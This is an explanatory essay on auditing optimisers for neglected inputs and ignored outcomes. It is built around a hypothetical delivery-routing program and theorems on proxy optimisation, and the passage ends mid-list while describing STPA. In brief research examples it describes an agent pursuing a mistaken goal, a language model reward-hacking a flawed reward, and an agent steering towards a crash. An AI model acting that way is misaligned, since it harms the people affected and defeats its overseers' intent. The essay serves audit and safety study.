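# Auditing optimising systems for neglected inputs and ignored outcomes

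## What it means for an optimiser to ignore something

An optimiser is a system that chooses actions, rankings or answers to score highly on some measure, called its objective. Its designers either write the objective down or have the system learn it from examples. Optimisers now make many decisions that people once made, such as how to route deliveries, how to order the posts in a news feed and which patients to select for extra care. Things outside the objective, including some that people care about a great deal, can get worse while the score improves. Auditing for neglected inputs and ignored outcomes means looking for those things in systems already in use.

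Some researchers use "optimiser" more narrowly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word for systems that search internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser in this sense because its designer did the searching. An ordinary image classifier generally isn't one either, although the training procedure that produced it is. The broad sense is more useful for an audit, since an omission does the same harm whether it entered during training or during a later search.

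Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in these mazes, so training cannot distinguish between the two goals. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the red objects. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a trained system will pursue the objective in its design documents.

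### A delivery program

Every morning, a program at a hypothetical parcel firm plans the order of each van's stops and the roads between them to minimise minutes per parcel. It forecasts the total time for each candidate route $r$ from three inputs: the distance $d$, a traffic reading $q$ and a road-surface reading $s$ from sensors on the vans.

$$\hat T(r) = \alpha + \beta_d\, d(r) + \beta_q\, q(r) + \beta_s\, s(r)$$

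It then picks the route with the lowest $\hat T(r)/n(r)$, where $n(r)$ is the number of parcels. The firm estimated the coefficients from past routes, and $\beta_s$ came out close to zero because vans cross rough roads almost as fast as smooth ones. So the program receives the surface reading but barely uses it. The formula has no term for driver fatigue.

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, break any optimisation into a decision variable (what the optimiser can set), an objective, and constraints that rule out some choices. Here the decision variable is the route, and the constraints are the size of the van and the end of the shift.

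A shift limit rules out routes that run too long, but it gives the program no reason to prefer one permitted route over another. If two routes both finish in time, the limit does not favour the one that leaves the driver less exhausted. Real routing models contain such limits. *Stochastic Fleet Size and Mix Consistent Vehicle Routing Problem* (2025), for example, requires every van to return to the distribution centre before the working day ends. Laufer and colleagues add that optimal solutions tend to lie at the edge of what their constraints allow, so a program with a shift limit may well fill the shift.

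Minutes per parcel is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome people care about, which here is something like cheap and dependable delivery. Designers use proxies because the real target is often hard to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why a good track record does not make a proxy safe to maximise. Let $M$ be the proxy and $V$ the target. Even if $\operatorname{Corr}(M,V) > 0$ in past data, a policy that maximises the expected value of $M$ need not maximise the expected value of $V$. When people planned the routes, light traffic may have both sped up deliveries and made the day better for everybody. The resulting correlation is weak evidence about what happens when a program chooses routes for their speed. Whether maximising a proxy does harm depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting.

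Laufer and colleagues discuss a risk-scoring algorithm that health services apply to about 200 million Americans a year. It predicted the future cost of care, though the quantity of interest was the need for care. Because Black patients had historically had less access to care, the algorithm recommended fewer of them for medical resources.

### Four ways to leave something out

A neglected input is information that bears on a good decision and that the system either never receives or receives and gives almost no weight. An ignored outcome is an effect of the system's decisions that people care about and that the objective does not count. That makes four cases, and the delivery program has one of each:

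1. *An input that nobody collects.* Some parcels go to fifth-floor flats in buildings without a lift. The firm has no record of stairs.
2. *An input that the firm collects and the program barely uses.* This is the road-surface reading.
3. *An outcome that somebody measures and the objective leaves out.* The firm's garage logs every repair to tyres and suspension, and the log plays no part in scoring routes.
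4. *An outcome that nobody measures.* This is driver fatigue.

An optimiser sometimes neglects an input because its objective leaves out an outcome that the input affects. Rough roads hardly change minutes per parcel, so a coefficient near zero for road surface is correct given the firm's objective. But the same roads wear out suspensions and, plausibly, drivers. If the firm added repair costs to the objective, the surface reading would gain weight without any change to the sensors.

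A blind spot is a neglected input or ignored outcome that routine monitoring also misses. Suppose an operations manager compares the garage's log with the route plans every month. Repairs are still an ignored outcome, because the program's objective does not count them, but they are not a blind spot. They would become one if the log never left the garage. Fatigue is a blind spot in both cases.

Theoretical work tends to merge the two kinds of ignored outcome. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off. It uses the term "unmentioned attributes" for everything the objective omits. In its example, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two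 in the objective. They could have measured diversity with some effort, while well-being is extremely hard to measure. The proof doesn't depend on this distinction, but auditors need it because the two omissions call for different work.

An optimiser can also sacrifice an outcome that its objective counts. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent with a fixed ingredient budget, whose objective includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It has accurate data on both. For some ways of trading the two off, its best plan is to serve as many cheap meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely. This fits none of the four cases, because satisfaction is in the objective, but the diners are no better off than if it had been left out. An auditor should therefore also look at the outcomes that the objective counts.

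### Which audits reach which omissions

An audit is a planned examination of a system by people or tools outside its own optimisation loop. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition: a systematic process in which a qualified party uses evidence to check whether an organisation's statements are accurate or whether it meets the standards that apply to it. For companies at the forefront of AI, the paper calls for that party to be independent and external. The broader definition used here also includes a safety officer at the parcel firm, as long as her pay doesn't depend on minutes per parcel.

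Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, model audits on aerospace certification, which requires an independent auditor, a systematic and traceable process, and evidence at the same level as the fault. If the fault belongs to the whole system, the auditor has to test the whole system. This matters a lot for ignored outcomes such as fatigue, which is an effect of the entire delivery operation and would not show up in a test of the forecasting formula alone. Davis and colleagues also observe that work labelled "AI audit" often lacks independent oversight.

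In the delivery case, an auditor cannot find the stairs by inspecting the program's code or data, because they are in neither. The auditor has to learn about them from people who know the work, most obviously the drivers. For automated decisions about people, *Representation Fidelity* (2026) similarly proposes using people's descriptions of themselves, in ordinary language, to find mismatches between the recorded features and the qualities those features should capture. Software with broader knowledge than the optimiser can sometimes help too. *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) reports that conventional routing programs in Indian e-commerce often produce routes that work poorly in practice, and that language models could spot faults such as a path across a park or a body of water.

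The road-surface reading is easier to find because the program already receives it. An auditor with access to the formula can read off $\beta_s$. An auditor without access can submit pairs of requests that differ only in road surface and compare the resulting plans. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes a narrow conception of AI auditing as only this kind of probing, which compares a system's outputs for different inputs. Probing cannot test for the stairs, because the program has no input for them that the auditor could vary. It also examines only the route plan, so it gives no information about the state of the van a month later.

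To audit for repairs, the auditor doesn't need to look inside the program. She needs records of the routes each van drove, records of what the garage later fixed, and permission to join the two. This is an example of what *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) calls large-scale impact audits, which look for a system's wider effects after its release. The paper distinguishes these from functional audits, which check whether a system still performs as intended.

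There is no record of fatigue to join, so the auditor has to create one, perhaps with a short reaction test at the end of some shifts. For a few outcomes the auditor cannot create a record either, which limits what any audit of them can conclude.

### Why an accuracy test is not enough

An accuracy test measures how well a system does on what it already counts. The parcel firm would compare forecast minutes with actual minutes on routes it had not used for fitting. The program could pass despite all four omissions. The comparison doesn't include repairs or fatigue, and the surface reading hardly affects minutes. The stairs do affect minutes, but the test can miss them too.

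Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use a standard calculation that shows how. Suppose the minutes for one stop follow

$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $X_1$ is the distance from the previous stop in kilometres, $X_2$ is the number of flights of stairs, and the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the distance and the stairs. If the firm fits minutes on distance alone, the slope it finds is

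$$b_1 = \beta_1 + \beta_2\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X_1, X_2)}{\operatorname{Var}(X_1)}.$$

Suppose each kilometre takes 3 minutes and each flight of stairs adds 1 minute. Suppose also that stops close together tend to be in tall buildings, so that each extra kilometre goes with half a flight less. The slope fitted on distance alone is then $3 + 1 \times (-0.5) = 2.5$ minutes per kilometre, which includes part of the effect of stairs. Forecasts are still right on average across the town, but drivers whose stops have more stairs than the distances suggest run late every day. If the firm expands to a suburb of bungalows, the program will underestimate how much time each extra kilometre adds there.

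More test data from the same town would not expose the problem. Mukundan and colleagues point out that randomly splitting one dataset into training and test samples can leave the same artefact in both. They claim more broadly that optimising over recorded variables cannot establish that those variables include the necessary information.

Ignoring outcomes also creates false confidence. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) uses the term "omitted payoff bias" for an algorithm that does worse on the full set of goals than its evaluation on a single goal led people to expect. Existing tests are mostly narrow. Davis and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 57% of the measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

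### Most omissions do no harm

An optimiser need not take everything into account, since a useful model leaves out nearly all of the world. Laufer and colleagues mention public-transit models that represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level, and a delivery model that assumes fixed fuel efficiency to avoid measuring how it varies with speed or traffic lights. *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents* (2015) treats selective attention as a practical necessity, because an agent that retains much information needs a large and unwieldy internal state. In *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), a decision-maker with limited memory may do best to ignore some possible states of the world entirely, but the reason to do so weakens as memory grows relative to the number of states.

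Even relevant information can be worth ignoring. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) studies agents whose uncertainty is represented by a set of probability distributions. An extra fact sometimes widens their uncertainty, and disregarding it is then the best decision in the worst case, much as many doctors would disregard a patient's address. *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment* (2020) considers an agent that must judge whether at least one of two facts holds, with limited resources for testing them. By symmetry both facts are equally relevant, yet an optimal strategy may test one and ignore the other. A weight near zero is therefore poor evidence either that an input is irrelevant or that something has gone wrong.

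Adding every missing variable does not solve the problem. Mukundan and colleagues warn that conditioning on a common effect of two other variables can bias a causal analysis, and that collecting more personal data needs its own justification.

The auditor faces the same difficulty as the optimiser, which *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) describes as knowing which stones to leave unturned without turning them. The delivery program also ignores street names and the colour of the vans, but those omissions are not worth an auditor's time. The auditor wants to know which omissions matter to the people the decisions affect. The auditor cannot determine this from the program's own numbers, because its objective gives fatigue a value of zero.

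Whether an omission matters has to be judged from outside the system, and the answer depends on the use. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Mismatches* that moderately good speech recognition is adequate for voicemail but not for court transcripts, where exact wording matters. The system might miss the same words in both. Laufer and colleagues define "neglect" as a failure to care for something properly, and they separate careless omissions from deliberate ones. For example, a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions. Whether the designers knew about the conditions affects their blame, but the optimisation model is the same either way, so an auditor who wants to assign blame needs other evidence.

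*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) holds that auditing by definition requires a predefined baseline, such as a technical specification or a law. But the parcel firm has a target for minutes per parcel and none for fatigue, so an auditor who checked only existing targets would find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, she has to write a criterion for fatigue and then test against it. Brundage and colleagues would allow this, since they argue that auditors should be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of merely validating the ones a company has chosen.

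The choice of criterion can decide the result. Vadlamani and colleagues recount the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in American courts for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positive rates and argued that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer, working from the same data but using a different definition of fairness, replied that the scores were calibrated across groups. If an auditor reports that the parcel firm's routes are too tiring, readers need to know how tired she thinks a driver may reasonably be, and whether she asked the drivers.

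## Why ignored outcomes get worse and why nobody notices

An outcome left out of an objective doesn't always get worse. A program that minimises minutes per parcel might leave drivers as tired as before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the omitted outcome must get worse, and an auditor can check whether a real system comes close to meeting them.

### The incomplete-objective theorem

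Their model describes the world by $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that a person values. Her utility $U(s)$ rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ cannot fall below a floor $b_i$. The person has to work through a robot, which stands for any AI agent. She gives it an objective that increases in some attributes and omits the rest. The robot then moves the world through feasible states towards the highest achievable value of that objective.

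If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. Suppose one were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly without affecting the score and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes. The score would go up, so this could not have been the final state. The argument doesn't depend on how the robot searches.

An attribute's floor may be tolerable, so a second theorem gives conditions under which the person is certain to lose. Suppose that, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states that give her at least $u$ is compact. This roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than $u$. Then, for any $u$, optimising any incomplete objective eventually brings her utility down to $u$ or lower, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.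 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that the guarantee fails without compactness. Diminishing returns tend to produce compactness, because trades that were worthwhile at first become harmful as the robot keeps making them.

### Speed against rest

Suppose the parcel firm cares about speed $s_1$ and driver rest $s_2$, neither of which can be negative. The two share a budget, $s_1 + s_2 \le 10$. The true value is $\sqrt{s_1} + \sqrt{s_2}$, so a little extra rest helps an exhausted driver more than a fresh one. The objective includes only $s_1$.

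| Speed (the score) | Rest | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The firm starts at $(2, 5)$ with 3 units of the budget unused. The program spends this slack on speed first, and everybody gains. After $(5, 5)$ each further unit of speed costs a unit of rest, and the true value changes at the rate

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{s_1}} - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{10 - s_1}},$$

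which is negative whenever $s_1$ is above 5. The program continues to $(10, 0)$, where the true value is lower than at the start.

The true value stays above its starting level until speed reaches about 9.7. Even a manager who could measure it would see an improvement almost until the end if she compared each month with the month before the program arrived. She would notice the decline sooner if she compared each month with the previous one.

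The robot uses up the slack first because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume it is efficient, meaning it never lowers an omitted attribute except to raise a counted one. A wasteful program could cut rest from the first day, though it would reach the same final state.

Economists had a similar result thirty years earlier. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider an employee who divides her effort between two tasks, $t_1$ and $t_2$. How much she dislikes the work depends only on the total, $t_1 + t_2$, and her employer can measure only the first task. If the employer pays any bonus for measured performance, she can earn more for the same total effort by moving effort from the second task to the first, so she abandons the second. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a flat wage, she has no reason to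 favour either task, so she is willing to divide that work as her employer asks. If the business is worthless without the second task, the best bonus is zero, even though the employer can measure the first. Holmström and Milgrom apply this to teachers, who might neglect curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depended on pupils' test scores.

That remedy doesn't work for the delivery program. A flat wage works because the employee has other reasons to do her job. A program that maximises only speed will choose the same routes if the firm halves the reward for speed. If the firm sets the reward to zero, the program has no basis for choosing routes.

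### What the firm could do about it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies and a combination of them. One is to forbid the robot to change any omitted attribute. Every gain in the score is then a gain in utility. In the example, rest stays at 5, speed rises to 5 and the program stops at the best possible state. (Landing exactly on the best state is luck. With rest fixed at 3, the program would stop at a value of 4.38.)

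Holding constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed is difficult, and it may also be the wrong goal. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the objective. A robot required to keep the height constant would have to keep cutting the tree. Likewise, a program that held drivers' rest constant would have to find them extra work on a quiet day.

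The other remedy is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals. Against a robot that may waste resources, this achieves nothing in the worst case. The robot could make a tiny gain in the score at an enormous cost to an omitted attribute, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Against an efficient robot, revision works if the objective always counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity, defined as

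$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

the utility gained per unit of cost. At $(2, 5)$ the sensitivity of speed is 0.35 and that of rest is 0.22, so the firm can safely tell the program to maximise speed for a while. At $(5, 5)$ they are equal and the firm should stop. If it noticed the problem only at $(8, 2)$, it should switch the objective to rest. The robot must also move slowly enough for the person to intervene in time.

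Combining the remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each step, the objective includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. Under further assumptions about the shapes of $U$ and $C$, this process converges to the best feasible state. But the NeurIPS reviewer objected that nobody can work out the sensitivities without knowing the true utility function, and that anyone who knew it could use it as the objective. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* makes the same objection and adds that some attributes may be impossible to measure.

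Neth prefers the more modest rule of running the optimiser until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. The firm would need to know only whether the true value is rising or falling. Checking that is much less work for an auditor than fully measuring everything that matters, though Neth concedes that even this is hard if effects arrive late or have several causes. A rise in sick leave, for example, could come from the routes or from a bad winter.

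### When maximising a proxy does no harm

Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the proofs rely heavily on the assumptions of strict increase. These assumptions make every attribute compete with every other for the same resources, and real attributes often don't. Changing the speed and rest example shows how much this competition matters.

Suppose faster routes get drivers home earlier, so rest is always half of speed. The budget then allows a speed of 6.67 and rest of 3.33. The true value rises all the way to 4.41, close to the best possible 4.47, so the firm loses very little by ignoring rest.

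Now suppose rest has its own budget, perhaps because relief drivers let the firm provide up to 5 units of rest at any speed. Lowering rest no longer frees anything for speed, so the proof that omitted attributes fall to their floors no longer applies. If rest stays at 5 and speed reaches 10, the true value is 5.40. But the objective still doesn't include rest, so if rest falls for an unrelated reason, such as the relief drivers leaving, the score won't change.

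Omitting an attribute can leave nobody worse off even when the attribute competes for resources and gets none. Neth gives the case of two features with $x + y \le 5$ and a true value of $x + 2y$. A unit of either feature uses the same amount of resources, but a unit of $y$ adds twice as much value, so the best plan puts everything into $y$. An optimiser that counts only $y$ chooses the same plan.

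Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition for predicting harm. It is too weak, because it guarantees a loss only if the floors are low enough. If the parcel firm had started at $(1, 1)$, with a true value of 2, the program's final state of $(10, 0)$ would have been an improvement. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can do harm even where such a limit exists.

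Neth proposes replacing it with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Under this condition, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than when they started. The parcel firm satisfies it at $(2, 5)$, since no state without rest is worth more than 3.16. An auditor who cannot write down anybody's utility function could still ask drivers and managers whether any gain in speed would make up for having no rest at all. The answer would concern only the long run, because neither Neth's results nor the original theorems establish how quickly the loss arrives.

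Even if the ignored outcome has always risen with the proxy, the correlation may not hold once the system optimises the proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example in which a language model gives one of three answers to a prompt. A flawed reward combines each answer's true acceptability with a spurious score.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Reward |
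|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and acceptability correlate at about 0.88 here because answer C is so rare. Average acceptability is 0.74 before training. A model trained to maximise the reward will always give answer C, which lowers average acceptability to 0.4. An auditor who sampled a few dozen answers before training might not have seen C at all.

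The optimiser's strength therefore matters as well as the proxy's quality. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. In the same model, however little information people can convey about that goal, some proxy lets a weak enough agent improve on the present.

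*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on the gap between the proxy and the true goal. If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme gaps, the highest-scoring cases are mostly good and optimisation remains useful. As extreme gaps become relatively more common, high scores come increasingly from error, and optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues go further and argue that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. This is a judgement about which case applies, and they say nobody can determine this in advance because nobody can write down the true goal.

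An optimiser can also cause a bad outcome by valuing it wrongly rather than ignoring it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* considers an agent whose values agree with people's values in all but a small share of possible states. In its example, an agent sets two railway switches, giving four possible states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. The agent gives the first three the same values but values the crash at 1, so it aims for the crash. The paper proves that if people regard no state as perfect, a single disagreement is enough for such an agent to exist. The proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce one, but it does mean that high agreement on test cases is weak evidence about what a strong optimiser will choose.

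Auditors therefore cannot rely on a clean result indefinitely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressure it will face. If the parcel firm replaces its route planner with one that searches a thousand times as many routes, the old audit provides little evidence about the new planner, even though the objective is the same.

### Why the error persists

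In the speed and rest example, anyone who tracked rest would have seen it fall as soon as speed passed 5. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) offers an explanation of why people may never look. The theory is about people, so after explaining it we will consider how it applies to a firm with a computer program.

The theory describes a person who repeatedly faces the same kind of decision. Her model of the world is mistaken and assigns zero probability to the truth. She is otherwise rational. She updates her beliefs correctly and can look up any past data without effort, but she attends only to what would be useful for her decisions if her model were correct.

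Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues use the example of a patient who takes a cold medicine. Suppose that 60% of colds clear up quickly with or without it, but she is certain that only 20% do without it. She is unsure how well the medicine works, so she keeps track of the colds she treats and correctly learns that 60% of them clear up quickly. She credits the medicine with the difference of 40 percentage points. Counting untreated colds, her own or her friends', would show her the mistake, but she sees no point in doing so because she thinks she already knows the answer.

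Her mistake is attentionally stable. To define this, let $n_t$ be everything she has noticed by time $t$, and compare how probable it is under her model and under the true one:

$$\frac{P(n_t \mid \text{her model})}{P(n_t \mid \text{true model})}.$$

Her model is unstable if this ratio can fall towards zero over time, because what she notices will eventually make the model look absurd compared with the truth. It is stable if some way of paying attention seems sufficient to her and does not let the ratio fall towards zero. The patient notices only treated colds, and both models predict those equally well once she has learned the 60%.

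Some mistakes are stable whatever the person wants. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove this for settings that repeat unchanged and in which payoffs don't depend on the past. Examples include being completely certain about everything relevant, ruling out outcomes that do occur (as when the patient believes that untreated colds never clear up quickly), and treating an informative signal as uninformative. The last two closely resemble ignored outcomes and neglected inputs, respectively.

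A mistaken belief that something is irrelevant can last because a person's goals may lead her to attend only to evidence that could, according to her own model, change her beliefs. If the model says that a signal carries no information, she has no reason to record it, and giving her better goals doesn't help, whether she is trying to maximise profit, safety or anything else. A mistaken belief that something matters is less likely to last. Somebody who believes that a useless oil sometimes makes people ten years younger, and who wants to know how often, will keep checking and eventually notice that it never happens.

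A smaller mistake can be easier to discover than a larger one. Suppose that half of untreated colds clear up quickly. A patient who thinks none of them do may never find out. If she is instead unsure whether the share is an eighth or a quarter, she may have a reason to count, and she will then find that neither figure is right. A mistake can also persist even if it does harm. People decide what to look at by the benefit they expect, and a person with a mistaken model of this kind expects no benefit from looking at what would correct it. For any such model, there is therefore some decision problem in which the mistake is both stable and harmful.

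### How people find out anyway

People sometimes discover such mistakes through what Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call incidental learning, when the data that a person collects for her own purposes happen to contradict her model. They discuss a bagel seller who chooses between two prices and has to report total profits for tax. He will notice an error about demand at the price he charges when he does his accounts, because his profits won't match his expectations. But his accounts will never reveal an error about demand at the other price, even if that price would earn him more. The example comes from a real business. Using the owner's own records, the economist Steven Levitt found that the owner set sensible quantities but poor prices.

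This helps to explain why an outsider can be useful. Suppose the seller knows that demand is low this year but is wrong about which price is best when demand is low. A consultant shares his mistaken idea but doesn't know whether demand is high or low. Unlike the seller, she has to study sales at both prices to find out, and the figures contradict what they both believed. An experiment by Esponda and colleagues, which Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite, fits this account. Participants repeatedly made the same kind of prediction and could see past results. Those who were told some of the underlying probabilities were less likely to correct their errors than those who had to learn these probabilities from the results.

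Delegating decisions can make mistakes harder to notice. Suppose a ride-share company sets prices with an algorithm whose model has demand changing smoothly with price, when in fact customers react much more strongly to a rise from \$14.99 to \$15.00 than to other one-cent rises. A manager setting prices by hand would have to study demand and might see the jump, but one who has delegated the task needs to notice only that the algorithm is running. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that if a person can hand over her decisions to something that does what she would have thought best, any mistaken model can be stable. They also prove that a mistake that is stable without access to a complete archive of past data remains stable with it, because the person has no reason to open the archive.

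### The seaweed farmers

The best-known field evidence comes from *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014), a study of seaweed farmers in Indonesia. The farmers tie pieces of raw seaweed, called pods, to lines in shallow water and harvest them some weeks later. They were experienced and could describe many details of their method, such as the spacing between pods, but 86% could not say how large their pods were.

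The researchers then ran trials with just over a hundred farmers on the farmers' own plots. They varied pod size, and for some farmers the spacing as well, and measured the yield of each variation. Pod size affected income, and the sizes the farmers normally used were far from the best. The farmers did not change pod size after taking part in the trials, even though they could see the seaweed growing. They changed their methods only after the researchers gave them summaries of the results that pointed out the relationship between pod size and earnings.

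This is close to what the theory predicts for a neglected signal. The data were readily available, and the farmers had good reason to want more income. The experiment shows less clearly why the summaries worked. A summary from a research team is also expert advice, so some farmers may have followed it because they trusted the source.

### From a farmer to a dashboard

At the parcel firm, this psychological theory could apply to the operations team, who see the delivery program's results on a dashboard and decide whether to leave it running. It doesn't apply to the program itself, whose small coefficient on road surface came from fitting past routes, not from a belief about which data deserve attention.

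It fits the garage log well. Anybody on the team could read the log and see repairs rising on certain routes. But if the team believes that routes don't affect repairs, the log seems useless for choosing routes. The team has checked the dashboard, where forecast and actual minutes agree, and like the bagel seller it has found nothing wrong. It has also delegated the choice of routes, so nobody has to think about individual roads, which might bring the potholes to mind.

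A dashboard may even be worse than a human mind in this respect. People notice some things they weren't looking for, and Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues admit that their theory exaggerates how completely a person can ignore what seems irrelevant. A depot manager who walks past the vans every morning may see a broken spring, but a dashboard shows only the quantities somebody chose to display, and that choice probably reflected the same beliefs that produced the objective.

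Fatigue fits the theory less well. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues deliberately assume that people have enough data to discover their mistake if they pay attention, so that inattention can be separated from ignorance. The parcel firm has no data on fatigue, which is the simplest explanation for why the team missed it. Inattention may still explain why nobody thought of collecting the data, but that extends the theory beyond what its proofs cover.

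A team also has more than one member. The garage supervisor has her own reasons to watch repairs, and the accountant has to pay for them, so one of them may learn by accident what the operations team never looks for. This helps only if they talk to each other. Team members can also have reasons to keep quiet. A manager whose bonus depends on minutes per parcel may know what is happening to the vans and not report it. The theory leaves out such motives, but an auditor has to consider them.

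Sudden events are another exception. If a driver falls asleep at the wheel, people will hear about it. The errors that last are mostly gradual, such as a repair bill that grows by 1% a month, because no single month's increase is surprising.

Even with these limits, the theory gives good reason to doubt the common reassurance that the firm would have noticed a problem because it keeps all the data. The archive result and the seaweed trials both suggest that keeping the data is not enough, so an auditor who merely gets a repairs chart added to the dashboard may change very little. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues suggest choosing information that already seems relevant to the people who hold the mistaken model. For a team that thinks in minutes per parcel, the auditor could show how many minutes each route loses while its vans are in the garage.

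## Listing what the system may have left out

The audit starts with a list of inputs the system may neglect and outcomes it may ignore, because later tests will usually miss any omission that isn't on the list. An auditor can show the operations team how many minutes its vans lose in the garage only if she has already thought of repairs. To vary one input and compare the resulting routes, she must first name the input, and to join two sets of records, she must know that the second set exists.

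Writing such a list is harder than judging one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured the difference in language models, which now write many of the answer keys and tests that developers use to check other systems. In one experiment, a model received a short list of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or wrote out every word that fitted the rule. If $S^*$ is the correct set and $\hat S$ is the set the model produces, the score is

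$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|\hat S \cap S^*|}{|\hat S| + |S^*|},$$

which equals 1 for a perfect match and falls with every missing or wrong member. Judging scored 0.60 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. Writing out the set scored only 0.26 and 0.48, even though every candidate was in front of the model.

Reviewers also tend to miss omissions. When researchers planted errors in an answer key, models caught wrong items six to seven times as often as omissions. Subtracting false alarms on correct keys leaves a detection rate of about 30 percentage points for wrong items and 9 for omissions, and the 9 is statistically compatible with zero. A reviewer can challenge a wrong item she sees, but to notice a missing one she has to redo the list herself. If the same holds for people, an auditor who wants a second opinion should ask a colleague to write a separate list before showing him hers.

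Chen and colleagues mostly tested models that answered without reasoning first. When they let GPT-5.1 reason, the gap nearly disappeared for sets defined by a short rule. It didn't reliably disappear for tests of computer code, where no such rule exists and the model has to work out the requirements from prose and examples. An audit is more like the code tests, since no short rule defines everything that matters about a delivery route.

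### Guide words and control loops

Safety engineers have methods for producing lists of this kind. One, from the chemical industry, is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team goes through a design one part at a time. For each part, the team states what should happen and combines this with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of" and "other than". For a pipe that should carry coolant, "no" and "less" prompt the team to ask what could stop or reduce the flow and what would happen next.

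An auditor can do the same with the delivery program. Its intended behaviour might be to receive the facts about each stop and send the driver a route she can finish in a shift. The table also uses "late", a guide word for timing.

| Guide word | Question | Possible candidate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Which facts about a stop never reach the program? | Flights of stairs |
| Less | Which facts reach it and hardly affect the route? | Road surface |
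| More | What does a faster route demand more of? | Effort from the driver |
| As well as | What else happens while the van follows the route? | Wear on the suspension, noise in side streets |
| Part of | Which part of the job does the forecast leave out? | Looking for somewhere to park |
| Late | What happens after the day's score is final? | Repairs, resignations |
| Other than | Who might drive this route other than the usual driver? | A temporary driver who doesn't know the town |

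A real team would not know the answers beforehand. People who have never carried a parcel upstairs could consider the guide word "no" without thinking of stairs. The guide words only ensure that the team asks about every part of the design, so the team needs members who can answer, such as a driver and someone from the garage. The operations team is poorly suited to doing this alone, because its members tend to look only at what they already believe is relevant.

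System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins with outcomes. It has four steps:

1. The team lists the losses that people want to avoid, such as an injured driver or a van off the road.
2. It draws a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back. At the parcel firm, the operations team sets the program's objective, the program instructs the drivers and the drivers control the vans.
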